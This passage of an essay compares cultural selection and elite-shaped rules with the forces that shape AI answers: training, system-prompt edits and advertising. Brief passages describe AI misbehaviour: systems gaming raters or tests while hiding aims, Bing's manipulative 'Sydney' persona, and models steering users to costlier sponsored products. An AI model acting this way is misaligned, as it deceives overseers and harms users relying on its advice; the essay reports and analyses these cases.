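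Payoff-biased copying is much faster because people can change their ways several times in one life. If neighbours compare results every year and the ratio grows by 5% a year, the same change takes 190 years, or about 23 years if the ratio grows by 50% a year. Groups can also learn from each other this way. Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* extends a standard model of imitation to a population divided into groups. In this model, norms that benefit a group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions.

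Copying of this kind works only when people can see what the successful are doing. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with gangs of lobster fishers. If one gang starts using radios, its neighbours can see the antennas on the boats and do the same. Outsiders may never notice that a gang keeps good accounts, so bookkeeping can spread only because gangs without it tend to fail while the others expand or multiply.

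For fast selection to work, people must also be able to see a method's benefits. A cassava cook who skips the last days of waiting looks as healthy as her neighbours and has more free time, so copying people who seem to be doing well could spread the worse method. Fast selection is therefore least reliable for slow, hidden dangers, where defenders of tradition most want people to defer. Those cases depend more on slow selection, in which groups fail.

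### Clans in New Guinea

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographic records of violent conflict among clans in Highland New Guinea to estimate how often groups fail. According to *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, they estimated that 10% of clans went extinct every 25 years. They inferred that a custom would need some 500 to 1,000 years to spread through such extinctions.

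A rough calculation gives a time of the same order. Suppose only clans without the better custom die out, and surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each generation. Going from 10% of clans to 90% takes about 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years. If some clans die out for unrelated reasons, such as poor land or a bad choice of allies, the custom takes longer to spread. The economist Robin Hanson worries that modern cultures change too fast for any such process to correct them.

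"Extinction" here means that a group ends as a social unit, and rarely that everyone dies. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, explain that most members of a defeated clan survive, flee and join other groups. The clan's customs may disappear as the refugees adopt their hosts' customs. This matters for the theory because refugees can change their customs but not their genes, which they carry into the winning group, soon making the groups genetically alike.

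The records show that the slow kind of selection had plenty of opportunity to work, but not that it favoured good customs. As Richerson and colleagues acknowledge, the New Guinea cases contain little information about which cultural variants the winners had and the losers lacked. A better-documented case comes from southern Sudan, where the Nuer and the Dinka both keep cattle. Nuer customs about bridewealth (the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's) led them to maintain larger tribal systems, so they could bring more fighters to a dispute. In the 19th and early 20th centuries they expanded rapidly at the expense of the Dinka, many of whom joined Nuer tribes. Here we know which custom made the difference, but it did so by increasing the number of men a tribe could bring to a fight. That doesn't show that Nuer bridewealth was good for brides, or for anyone in peacetime.

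Critics doubt parts of the theory behind these cases. In the standard version, groups stay different because people tend to copy the majority around them and because they punish those who don't. Without conformity, punishment or something similar, migrants would blur the differences, and groups would vary too little for competition between them to have much effect. *Why humans might help strangers* cites evolutionary models in which non-conformists do better than conformists, and others in which conformity makes it harder for helpful behaviour to evolve. Defenders reply that some of the models give different results because they are built on different assumptions about what keeps groups distinct.

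Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete, but thinks that people evaluate and reshape their norms out of self-interest instead of just absorbing them. This often has much the same result as competition between groups, because a person's fortunes usually depend on the group's, especially in wartime. If Smith is right, people deliberately shaped some of the norms that seem to come from blind selection, and the record contains fewer pure cases of success without understanding than Henrich's readers might suppose.

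A more recent objection concerns whole societies. The biologist Daniel McShea distinguishes selection among things that merely last, things that grow and things that reproduce, and argues that only the last kind builds complex adaptations. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, agrees with him that human societies evolve mostly by lasting and growing. Nejad Kourki is arguing against the idea that societies have become something like organisms, so his point barely weakens the case for cassava recipes, which cooks have copied many times. It does count against treating all of an old country's institutions as a finely adjusted design. A country may last because it is large or hard to invade, and its survival is then a single, crude test of thousands of arrangements at once.

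### Beliefs that destroy their believers

Selection may at least rule out the worst practices, a protection that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Jan Kulveit, that paper's first-named author, argues in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026) that the protection is real but limited, and that AI could remove it.

In 1856, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa named Nongqawuse had a vision and prophesied that the dead would return with finer herds and force the British colonizers to leave, but only if the Xhosa first slaughtered their own animals and got rid of their grain. An epidemic was already killing cattle, which made the prophecy more plausible. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 animals. A year later, about 40,000 people had starved to death, and survivors had to seek help from the colonizers they had hoped to expel. Kulveit observes that nobody seems to believe the prophecy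 today, in his view because the belief destroyed the community that held it.

Kulveit compares this with infectious disease. A germ that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, which is why Ebola has spread less than COVID. Similarly, a belief can exploit the people who hold it, but it can't do them unlimited damage and persist. He adds that the worst lasting ideologies tend to direct their harm at outsiders. Selection therefore limits how much a lasting belief can harm its own community, but the limit still allows a lot of harm. One of his commenters mentions that people in China took toxic elixirs of immortality for centuries, while handwashing caught on only recently. An elixir can poison many of the people who take it without destroying their society.

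The limit on a germ's deadliness no longer holds when the germ spreads mainly in one species and occasionally infects another, because its success doesn't depend on the second species surviving. Kulveit thinks culture could make a similar jump. Until now, every recipe, song and ideology has needed human minds to spread. AI systems can now produce such things and pass them on, increasingly to one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that this will favour ideas that AI systems find easy to process and transmit, or that benefit AI systems. If such ideas no longer depend on people, they can keep spreading even if they ruin people. Kulveit thinks successful ideas would more likely persuade people to pour resources into spreading them, and he does not expect a repeat of mass self-destruction.

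One commenter objected that the Xhosa did not die out. They number more than nine million and are the second-largest ethnic group in South Africa. Kulveit's claim was about the belief, which did vanish, but with so many Xhosa surviving, a lack of people to hold it can't explain why. The prophecy promised specific events, and the survivors could see that these hadn't happened. Such correction by experience is quicker than selection by death, but it works only when a belief makes predictions that people can check.

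The same commenter said that the argument proves too much. Most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa minds to spread, so by Kulveit's reasoning they should have evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa, and plainly they haven't. Another commenter answered that we should expect such ideas to evolve without regard to their effect on the Xhosa, since harming the Xhosa doesn't help an idea spread. The answer seems right, and it weakens Kulveit's conclusion without refuting it. Culture carried by AI would lose one safeguard against harming people, but that loss would not make it evolve to harm them. Such culture can still do a lot of harm, as colonized peoples found when they met laws and economic ideas that had spread without depending on them.

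Other readers pointed to social media, where platforms already spread ideas regardless of what happens to the people who believe them. One of them judged the results bad but far from the end of civilization. He put the chance of a catastrophic version at perhaps 10%, provided that people have trustworthy AI advisers to help them resist manipulation. His estimate therefore assumes that AI advisers can be trusted, which has yet to be shown. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions a protection that does not rely on selection. People deliberately guide their culture through education, criticism and decisions about what to publish, and they could continue to do so even if AI systems produced most of it.

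If a village's way of preparing cassava poisons everyone who uses it, the method dies out with its users. An AI oracle that harms one town with bad advice will give the same advice to the next town that asks, until somebody traces the harm to the advice and the developer changes the system. Another of Kulveit's commenters pointed out that people can notice when a subgroup adopts an idea and then suffers, but they have no such comparison for beliefs that everyone adopts at once.

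### What selects an AI system's answers

An AI system does have a selection history. Its developers adjust it through a huge number of small trials, testers compare its answers, customers choose between it and its rivals, and it learns from text that contains the results of centuries of human experience. It has been through more rounds of selection than any tradition.

But surviving a round of selection is evidence that a variant is good only if a bad variant is less likely to survive it. If both survive each round with probability 0.98, the likelihood ratio is still 1 after a million rounds. So for each kind of selection, we have to ask what it favours and whether harmful advice would have failed.

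For most of its training, a language model predicts the next word or fragment of a word in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal settings to make the actual continuation more probable. This favours whatever helps to predict what people write. Accurate information often helps, since many writers get things right. But where most writers are wrong, a model that reproduces their mistake scores better than one that corrects it. For example, a model trained on everything the Fore said about kuru before doctors arrived would have learned to attribute the disease to sorcerers.

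Developers then commonly refine the model with human ratings. Raters compare answers to the same question, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This filters out rude, confused or obviously false answers, but it favours what looks good to a rater before anyone has acted on the advice, as if villagers had judged recipes by reading them. When the question is beyond the rater's competence, a persuasive answer may win as often as a sound one. A misaligned system that had learned to give testers what they want would also pass as often as a system without hidden aims.

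Some training uses results that a machine can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof-checker accepts a formal proof. This is the closest that training comes to the wheel experiment, and repeated success is good evidence of skill at tasks of that kind, although a program can sometimes pass its tests without doing what its user needed. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to questions that no machine can check.

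Market competition resembles payoff-biased copying and shares its limits. Customers leave a system whose code crashes or whose recipes taste foul, and developers withdraw models that lose business. Competition is therefore a useful test of advice that fails quickly and visibly. It is a poor test of pension advice, because mistakes may not show for decades. Companies have also been selling chatbots for only a few years, so there have been few rounds of selection. Records of real use might eventually provide better evidence, if someone collects the outcomes.

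The best argument that an AI oracle has a selection history is that it learned from text that includes traditional recipes, engineering standards and the results of drug trials. If someone asks how to prepare bitter cassava and the oracle accurately repeats the Tukanoan method, the method's history supports the answer, and the user needs to trust the oracle only to copy correctly. If the oracle offers a quicker method of its own, that history doesn't support it, because the step it leaves out may be the one that removed the poison. On the ratio used earlier, the first answer might deserve a 5.5 and the second a 1, yet the oracle would present both in the same confident prose.

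Much advice falls between the two. An oracle may combine several tested practices into a plan that nobody has tried. Tests of the parts do not cover the combination, just as separate trials of two drugs do not show that they are safe together. A model also learns the biases of the written record. That record tends to omit skills that are hard to put into words, such as the Hadza bow makers' feel for a stave, and people report failures less often than successes, which is one reason Hong and Henrich gave for diviners' good reputation.

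AI systems are now adding to the record. Kulveit recounts that in May 2024 Google's AI told people to put glue in pizza sauce if the cheese slid off, drawing on a Reddit joke from 11 years earlier. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article as support for using an eighth of a cup of glue. The recipe now had a source and a measured quantity, like a tested recipe, although no cook would have settled on it.

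*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a stranger example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so later models learned from text about Sydney. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm has been small, but the pattern did not have to be useful to anyone to persist, because models reproduce it easily. As more text comes from AI systems, finding the same advice in many places will be weaker evidence that people have tried it. Someone who hears from a chatbot that a remedy is long established would do well to look for an account of its use that predates chatbots.

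## Finding whose interests shaped a tradition

An old account of a remedy can show that people used it, but may not show who wanted them to. This matters for the comparison with an AI oracle because a tradition seems to have the advantage that no company made it. Hayek described moral rules that spread without anyone planning them, and if nobody designed a practice, nobody designed it for their own benefit. That is plausible for a method of preparing cassava, but much less so for rules about who gets the best meat or who must obey whom, since these were often made by people who often gained from them.

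### How power can shape rules

Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, propose that rules reflect what the parties best able to enforce their wishes want. They call this the *self-interested enforcement* hypothesis. By a rule they mean a guideline for behaviour that everyone in a community knows and that somebody enforces. The hypothesis rests on four assumptions:

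1. People can tell, at least roughly, how other people's behaviour affects them.
2. They tend to prefer behaviour that benefits them.
3. They try to bring that behaviour about by punishing, rewarding, damaging reputations or deceiving.
4. Some people are better at this than others.

Deception is more common than people might think. Parents lie to children to control them, and in many small societies men dress as monsters to keep order and collect goods.

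Standard models of cultural group selection leave out some of these assumptions, even though they sound obvious. In those models, people punish rule-breakers because they see others doing so, or because they would face punishment themselves if they didn't. Everyone who punishes also loses the same amount by doing it. Suppose a man gains 2 units by breaking a rule and loses 5 when his neighbours punish him. He will comply whether the rule requires him to share his meat or to burn it. Such enforcement can sustain any norm, so which norms last has to depend on competition between groups.

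But if enforcing rules is easier for some people than for others, the rules depend partly on who holds power and who can organize. Suppose enforcing a rule takes 1 unit of effort for a chief with armed followers and 10 for a commoner acting alone. If each would gain the equivalent of 4 units from a rule that suited him, only the chief's rule is worth enforcing. Ten commoners who shared the effort would each contribute 1 unit, so they could have a rule of their own if they could agree on one.

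Singh and colleagues derive eight predictions. Where power is unequal, the powerful should create rules by enforcing what they want, and the rules should favour them. The bias should grow with the gap in power and shrink as the powerful share more interests with everyone else. Where power is roughly equal, people should agree on rules that benefit them all, and close-knit groups should be better at getting individuals to give up private gains. Rules should change when power shifts or when the enforcers learn of other rules that would benefit them more.

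### Fathers, elders and chiefs

In 1960, the ethnographer Ruud published a study of more than 600 rules among the Malagasy of Madagascar. Singh and colleagues point to 39 that concern authority in the household, most of which govern how a man's wife and children must treat him. Children could not eat before their father, say his name, walk in front of him or tap him on the shoulder. A son had to pay his father before shaving his beard. Nobody could bring a case against the father, even if he was wrong. Families backed these rules with supernatural threats, such as an early death, and sometimes with expulsion. When a father died, his privileges usually went to the oldest son.

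These rules are plainly biased, but they make up only about 6% of Ruud's list. The list also has 94 rules about animals and 57 about pregnancy and birth, and Singh and colleagues do not examine who benefited from those.

Food taboos that favour men or elders turn up among the Sirionó and Sanumá of South America, the Aranda of Australia, the Etoro of Papua New Guinea and the Hadza. The ethnographers Spencer and Gillen wrote in 1927 that the Aranda taboos were evidently meant to keep the best things for older people, especially older men. To a young person who obeys it, such a taboo can look the same as one that protects him from poison.

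The anthropologist Edmund Leach studied the Kachin of highland Burma, who lived under two kinds of political arrangement. In some networks of villages, families and villages regarded one another as equals. In others, families had ranks and a single chief controlled every settlement. The rules differed accordingly:

| Subject | Networks of equals (*gumlao*) | Ranked networks (*gumsa*) |
|---|---|---|
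| Tribute | Villagers owe headmen nothing | Villagers unrelated to the chief give up a hind leg of each four-footed animal they kill |
| Compensation for an offence | The same for every rank | Higher if the victim has high rank |
| Sacrifices | Each village makes its own | Only the chief may perform major ones |

Irving Goldman found a similar pattern when he compared nineteen Polynesian societies in 1955. Among the Maori, whom he classed as "traditional", chiefs rarely used force. In "open" societies, such as the Marquesas, they used it mainly against outsiders. In "stratified" Tonga and Tahiti, rulers punished their own people severely and capriciously. There, more food went to chiefs and gentry, commoners lost their property rights, elites took over ritual, and human sacrifice became an institution.

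These examples show that the powerful can bend rules in their own favour in very different societies. They can't show how often this happens, because Singh and colleagues chose cases that illustrate their hypothesis rather than sampling rules. Singh and colleagues do discuss one awkward result. If people share food because they depend on one another, they should share less once they can rely on markets, yet Gurven and colleagues found in 2015 that Tsimane households in Bolivia with more market involvement had not weakened their sharing norms. Singh and colleagues answer that markets had not freed these households from risk, so they probably still needed their neighbours. This may well be right, but if defenders of a hypothesis can always find such an explanation afterwards, no result will count against it.

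The Kachin and Polynesian comparisons have a further weakness, because a chief's right to a hind leg is part of what makes him powerful, so we would expect to find the right and the power together. A better test would measure power separately, for instance by counting a chief's armed followers, or would look at places where power changed before the institutions did. Singh and colleagues have a few cases of the second kind. Among the Suri of East Africa, younger men acquired guns and wealth, and the institutions their elders had used to keep order then decayed. Much the same happened among the Enga of Papua New Guinea after young men got shotguns and M16s in the 1990s, although Enga leaders seem to be regaining control.

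Peter Leeson's comparison of merchant and pirate ships is also useful because their crews did similar work. Merchant owners hired captains whom the law allowed to use force, and the rules on board favoured the captain. Pirates owned their ships jointly, and no law backed their captains. Their rules were more democratic, and they shared more.

### Rules with known authors

Nobody knows who started most old customs, but where records exist, they often show who started or changed one. After a Cheyenne man borrowed another man's horse without permission, the chiefs settled the quarrel and announced that borrowers now had to ask, and that anyone who tried to keep a borrowed horse would be whipped. Shaka Zulu created a year of mourning. Hawaii's ruling class abolished the whole taboo system.

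Some traditions are also younger than they look. In *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), which he edited with Terence Ranger, Eric Hobsbawm examined the traditions of Western nations after the Industrial Revolution and found that leaders had often introduced them for political purposes. Singh and colleagues cite his account of the French Third Republic, whose leaders set up secular primary schools to turn peasants into Frenchmen and Frenchmen into good republicans. The Republic's leaders also established public holidays that commemorated the state's history and power.

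If people think a practice is older than it is, they will overrate its survival as evidence. With the illustrative survival rates used earlier, the likelihood ratio is about 5.5 for a practice twenty generations old, but only about 1.3 for one three generations old.

A rule can be good even if the person who made it stood to gain from it. The Cheyenne chiefs' rule prevented fights over horses, which helped everybody. As Chesterton argued, whoever put up a fence presumably had a reason, but the reason may have been to keep the neighbours off land they used to share.

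### Human sacrifice in Austronesian societies

A 2016 study in *Nature* by Joseph Watts and colleagues avoids some of the problems with hand-picked examples. It compares 93 Austronesian-speaking cultures, whose language family spread from Taiwan across the Pacific and as far west as Madagascar. The researchers used records of each culture as it was before colonization and conversion to a major world religion.

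According to the Max Planck Society's *The dark side of religion*, 40 of the 93 cultures practised some form of ritual killing. People were killed, for example, at a leader's burial, to inaugurate a boat or house, or for breaking a taboo. Priests and chiefs usually ordered the killings, and the victims were usually people of low status, such as slaves. The practice occurred in 5 of the 20 most egalitarian cultures (25%), 17 of the 46 moderately stratified ones (37%) and 18 of the 27 highly stratified ones (67%).

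These percentages don't show that sacrifice supported inequality, since inequality might have led to sacrifice. Related cultures also aren't independent cases. If one ancestral people had both chiefs and sacrifice, and ten later peoples inherited both, the ten should count as one case.

*Cultural macroevolution matters* (Gray and Watts, 2017) explains how the team dealt with these difficulties. The researchers used language family trees as a guide to which cultures shared ancestors. A culture can have sacrifice, inherited inequality, both or neither, and a computer program estimated how readily cultures moved between these four states along the branches of the tree. In one model, having sacrifice doesn't affect how readily a culture gains or loses inequality, while in the other it can. Since nobody knows the true tree, the team used 4,200 of the most likely ones.

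The results supported the second model. Unequal cultures with sacrifice were more likely to stay unequal than those without it, and sacrifice also seems to have helped rigid class systems emerge. The team concluded that elites used sacrifice to keep their position.

The estimated rates fit that conclusion, but they are not direct evidence of what the elites intended. In Scientific American's *How Human Sacrifice Propped Up the Social Order*, the anthropologist Michael Winkelman raises another doubt. He suspects that the study measured socially approved killing in general, since some of the killings punished offenders or frightened the lower classes.

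Other critics caution that customs pass between neighbouring cultures much more freely than traits do between species. Gray and Watts reply with simulations in which their methods recovered the correct language trees despite realistic amounts of borrowing. This defends the trees well, but sacrifice could still have spread between islands by a different route from the languages.

A later study makes the order of events look less certain. In *Coevolution of religious and political authority in Austronesian societies*, Sheehan, Watts and colleagues (2022) examined 97 societies using a newer method that grades authority on four levels and adjusts for the distance between societies. Their model gave a 97% probability that greater political authority leads to greater religious authority, and a 94% probability of the reverse. They found no clear sign that either came first, and they say a third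 factor may have driven both. They did not retest human sacrifice, but their result is a reason to be cautious about calling it "the driving force", as one member of the 2016 team did.

### The reply from cultural group selection

Defenders of cultural group selection can accept that elites shape rules for their own benefit but argue that competition between groups limits this. If a chief's rules leave his people poor, divided or unwilling to fight, a better-run neighbour may defeat them. Peter Turchin, a scholar of cultural evolution, made this argument in response to the sacrifice study, and Safranski quotes him at length in *Turchin on Human Sacrifice and Society*. Turchin thinks war favoured large societies with chains of command, whose leaders then abused their power. Human sacrifice may have helped those leaders keep commoners down, but he sees it as a harmful side effect. In his view,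 extreme inequality destroyed cooperation between rulers and ruled, so early despotic states were prone to rebellion and conquest, and less unequal societies replaced them.

Turchin also objects that the 93 cultures include no very large society. If sacrifice stabilizes hierarchies, it should persist as societies grow to millions of people. Neatorama's *Did Human Sacrifice Help People Form Complex Societies* (2018) describes a then-unpublished finding from the team behind Seshat, a historical database that includes empires of tens of millions. The team found that sacrifice becomes destabilizing in societies of more than about 100,000 people.

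Safranski points out that the Aztecs, who numbered at least five million, sacrificed people until the Spanish conquered them. But his account of their defeat partly supports Turchin. Aztec warriors needed prisoners to sacrifice, so they tried to capture enemies they could have killed, which hampered them against the Spanish.

Part of this dispute disappears once we distinguish what helps a hierarchy from what helps its society. Gray and Watts say that sacrifice need not have served the whole group. A ruling class can keep its power while its society grows weaker relative to its neighbours. On either account, sacrifice lasted for a long time among people whom it terrorized, so its survival is not evidence that it was good for them.

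Researchers disagree more deeply about whether people can design rules at all. Chudek, Zhao and Henrich argued in 2013 that people are usually bad at foreseeing how complicated processes will turn out, so deliberate design matters little. Singh and colleagues answer with cases such as Ambae, an island in Vanuatu. When colonial control receded there, the men of one village asked what caused most of their conflicts and what the penalties should be, then wrote laws on theft, drunkenness, gossip and straying animals. Both sides could be right about different effects of a rule. A chief can foresee that tribute will bring him meat, but not how it will affect the size of his population over three centuries. Self-interest would then shape the effects that people can foresee, and selection would act on the rest.

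Singh and colleagues accept that cultural group selection occurs. They describe several ways in which it interacts with self-interested enforcement:

- Interested parties supply new variants. Shang Yang, a statesman in the Chinese state of Qin, introduced reforms that weakened the slave-owning aristocracy and strengthened the landlords he advised. The reforms also mobilized so many resources that Qin conquered its neighbours and founded the first unified Chinese empire.
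- Elites ruin their own group. In Sierra Leone, two successive prime ministers took so much in taxes that production suffered and schools and roads fell apart. One of them also replaced the army with private units loyal to him. When rebels crossed the border in 1991, the state could not resist them.
- Rulers keep out better arrangements. Nicholas I of Russia and Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary blocked factories and railways, apparently because they feared that peasants who gathered in cities would organize.
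- Officials fail to carry out a ruler's reforms. Peter the Great tried to copy successful European institutions, but many of his changes would not have benefited the provincial officials who had to enforce them, and came to nothing.
- Where the enforcers' interests match the group's, or power is widely shared, groups adopt their neighbours' useful rules. Here both theories predict the same thing.

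Copying between groups is therefore less reassuring than it may seem from the last section's models. A group's most powerful members often decide what it copies, and they have reason to choose what benefits them. After Reconstruction, for example, legislatures across the American South copied racial segregation laws from one another.

Elites also have the advantage of speed. A custom may need centuries to spread through the extinction of clans, while a chief can announce a new rule in an afternoon. At any time, competition between groups will have barely begun to test many of the rules in force.

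### What kept traditional elites in check

Many elites had to live with the results of their own rules. Singh and colleagues use the *mit'a*, a system of compulsory labour in the Andes, to illustrate what happens when that changes. Under the Incas it supported priests and filled the king's stores, but it also contributed to towns and a working postal service. The Spanish took the system over and required communities to send a seventh of their adult men to silver and mercury mines, with the revenue going to the crown. The labour duty had the same name and a long history, but it now served rulers who had much less stake in the workers' welfare.

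Rivals also limited elites. *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies* (Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, 2016) treats rules as bargains among the people who live under them. Among mobile foragers, nobody could easily dominate the bargaining because lethal weapons made differences in strength matter less, people depended on one another for food and defence, and one man could hardly keep a large animal to himself. Groups punished offenders with ridicule, exclusion and sometimes execution.

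Bargains of this kind can also last in farming societies. For about a thousand years, Spanish farmers who share irrigation canals have met in assemblies to design the rules they themselves must follow, such as how much water each may take and what happens to cheats.

People who can leave are harder to exploit. Foragers often moved between camps, but permanent farming, especially with irrigation, tied families to their land. Farmers could also store food, which gave ambitious men a surplus to control. Powers and colleagues think these changes let despotic leaders skew rules in their own favour. If so, a social rule that arose among mobile foragers deserves somewhat less suspicion than one that arose among farmers under a chief.

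Finally, most traditional elites had limited reach. A Malagasy father controlled one household, and even Peter the Great depended on provincial officials who could ignore him. People elsewhere lived by different rules, so they could compare the results. None of these limits was reliable. The slaves whom Austronesian chiefs sacrificed had no bargaining power, and probably few had anywhere to go.

### Questions to ask about a particular tradition

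Someone deciding how far to trust a traditional rule can look for signs of these interests:

1. Who gains? A rule that protects people should apply to those in danger for as long as the danger lasts, as the Fijian taboos roughly do. A food taboo that ends when a man becomes an elder follows status, which is suspicious unless the food is somehow safer for the old.
2. Who enforces it? The people who punish offenders may also be the ones who explain what the rule is for. If they are exempt from it themselves, their explanation deserves less weight.
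3. Who could refuse? Consent means more from an irrigator with a vote in the assembly, or a forager who can join another camp, than from a slave or a child.
4. What happened when power shifted? If a rule collapsed as soon as its beneficiaries lost power, they were probably what kept it going. If people kept it up with nobody to make them, they may have found it useful, though habit can also preserve a rule for a while.

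Technical practices usually reflect the interests of the powerful less than social rules do. Singh and colleagues don't count the rules of thumb people follow in their own work as rules, so their hypothesis doesn't cover a cook's method unless somebody enforces it. A bad method can also harm powerful people as much as anyone else. If a chief ordered his cooks to skip a step in processing cassava, he would also eat the cyanide left in the food.

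But a technical practice can have a social rule attached to it. Chemistry explains why somebody has to spend a quarter of the day processing bitter cassava, but not why Tukanoan women are the ones who do it. Specialists who charge for a technique, as diviners do, also have a reason to overstate how well it works.

The claim that traditions had no interested designer is therefore fairly safe for recipes and tools, but often false for rules about obedience, property, worship and the sharing of food. Even these rules differ from a designed adviser, because they were shaped by a great many fathers, elders and chiefs, who each had power over relatively few people and whose interests often conflicted. A company that makes an AI oracle can have its own interests and can affect the advice that all its users receive at once.

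Many separate authors make a tradition more trustworthy only if their interests differed. If unconnected societies under different kinds of rulers arrived at the same rule, the rule's usefulness explains this better than any one ruler's ambition. But elders in South America, Africa, Australia and New Guinea all seem to have wanted the best food, and the taboos in all these places reserved it for them.

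## Finding whose interests shape an AI system's answers

Anyone can work out whom a food taboo favours by watching who gets the best meat. It is harder to see whom an AI oracle's answers favour, partly because bias can enter them in several ways. The company that runs the system may want particular answers for commercial or political reasons. Training may have rewarded answers that please users, whether or not the answers help them. The system may also have acquired aims in training that nobody intended, which would make it misaligned. The source of the bias matters because a company can decide to stop favouring itself but can't correct an aim it doesn't know about.

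### Political aims of the maker

A company can change a chatbot's answers most quickly by editing its *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which users don't normally see. An edit needs no retraining and can affect every user at once.

The best-documented edits concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts that Grok had named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, xAI admitted that someone had changed the prompt to shield both men, and it blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Grok's answers stayed milder after xAI removed the change, and in April it still did not repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt was the same as before. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also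 using other controls, such as further training. A routine model update could have had the same effect, but in either case someone who read only the prompt would have missed the cause.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball player or a picture of a dog. Musk has often promoted this claim. According to an xAI statement reprinted by IT-Online, an unauthorized change had added an instruction for Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor answers around the clock.

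Neither case proves that Musk ordered anything. But if xAI's account is true, a single employee was able to change what Grok told users about politics before the company found out.

A company can also sell an AI system partly on its political leaning. In March 2026, xAI told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" (*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). OpenAI told the same outlet that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. That figure comes from OpenAI's own tests and depends on what they can detect.

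Researchers outside xAI have measured the political slant of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) used four AI models to compare 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments. All four models, including Grok itself, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right and was harder on social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured. The study doesn't identify the cause of this slant, which could be xAI's instructions, its training methods or the text that Grok learned from.

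*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) cites earlier research that found less bias in Wikipedia articles with more revisions, presumably because editors correct one another. Grokipedia replaces those editors with a single author. That author also influences people who don't read Grokipedia, because other AI systems cite it. They had done so about 356,000 times by March 2026, five months after its launch.

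### Advertising

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort for the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* (2026). OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States in February, on its free and cheapest paid plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will be labeled and will not influence answers, and that advertisers will not see conversations. The company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

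Other makers have different rules. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares several of them, and Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans* reports Google's position on Gemini in early 2026.

| Assistant | What its maker says about ads |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Labelled ads may appear below answers on the two cheapest plans and do not influence the answers |
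| Copilot (Microsoft) | Ads appear below the answer, draw on the whole conversation and come with a line explaining the connection |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No ads, no sponsored links beside conversations and no unsolicited product placements |
| Gemini (Google) | No plans for ads |

OpenAI also keeps its ad and answer systems technically separate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that separate software turns the conversation into search queries, while a language model nominates suitable ads. If this works as described, advertisers cannot directly change an answer.

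Ads could still influence answers indirectly, because a company that earns money from them has a reason to train its next model to give answers that keep people chatting or interested in buying things. OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but the incentive is growing. Its ads had reached 89 countries by October 2026, and at the end of August it reported annualized ad revenue of $1 billion.

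OpenAI has already changed its advertising rules for ChatGPT. At first, it kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. By August it accepted some health and finance ads, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four rule changes since March. In October, Marketing Brew's *OpenAI rolls out new visual ad format, measurement tools for ChatGPT ads* reported that the company was accepting ads from more regulated industries and testing several ads in some replies. OpenAI has also stopped taking ads from companies whose image and audio tools compete with its own, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Linking Visual Ads With ChatGPT Images* (2026). None of this shows that any answer has changed, but the company has revised other parts of its advertising policy within months.

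The promise about answers is also hard for outsiders to verify. Hindustan Times noted in January that nobody had independently confirmed OpenAI's claims. The company has since begun to develop pilot checks with two outside firms. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* describes these as checks on whether ads appear in suitable conversations, which is what advertisers worry about. They do not test whether ChatGPT recommends advertisers' products more often.

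If a company decided to slant its recommendations, most models would probably comply. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 leading models. When the operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight, most models recommended it although it was about twice as expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* also reports that, among defences ordinary users could manage, a short request for a comparison table worked best. It cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

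A table probably helps because it puts the prices side by side, so a more expensive flight is obvious. It would help less with choosing a pension or treating a child's anxiety, since the user might not know which columns matter.

Paid content can also reach an answer without the maker's involvement. AI agents, which carry out tasks using outside software, often get information from other companies' tools, some of which insert ads into their results. *Ads for Agents* (2026) checked these ads for five kinds of disclosure: a sponsored label, the advertiser's identity, the reason for the selection, the commercial relationship and separation from ordinary results. Only four ads had four of these. Markers within the text disclosed the commercial relationship in 75.8% of cases but rarely separated the ad from the other results. An assistant that carries no ads of its own could therefore present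 a paid recommendation as an ordinary finding.

### Training on users' approval

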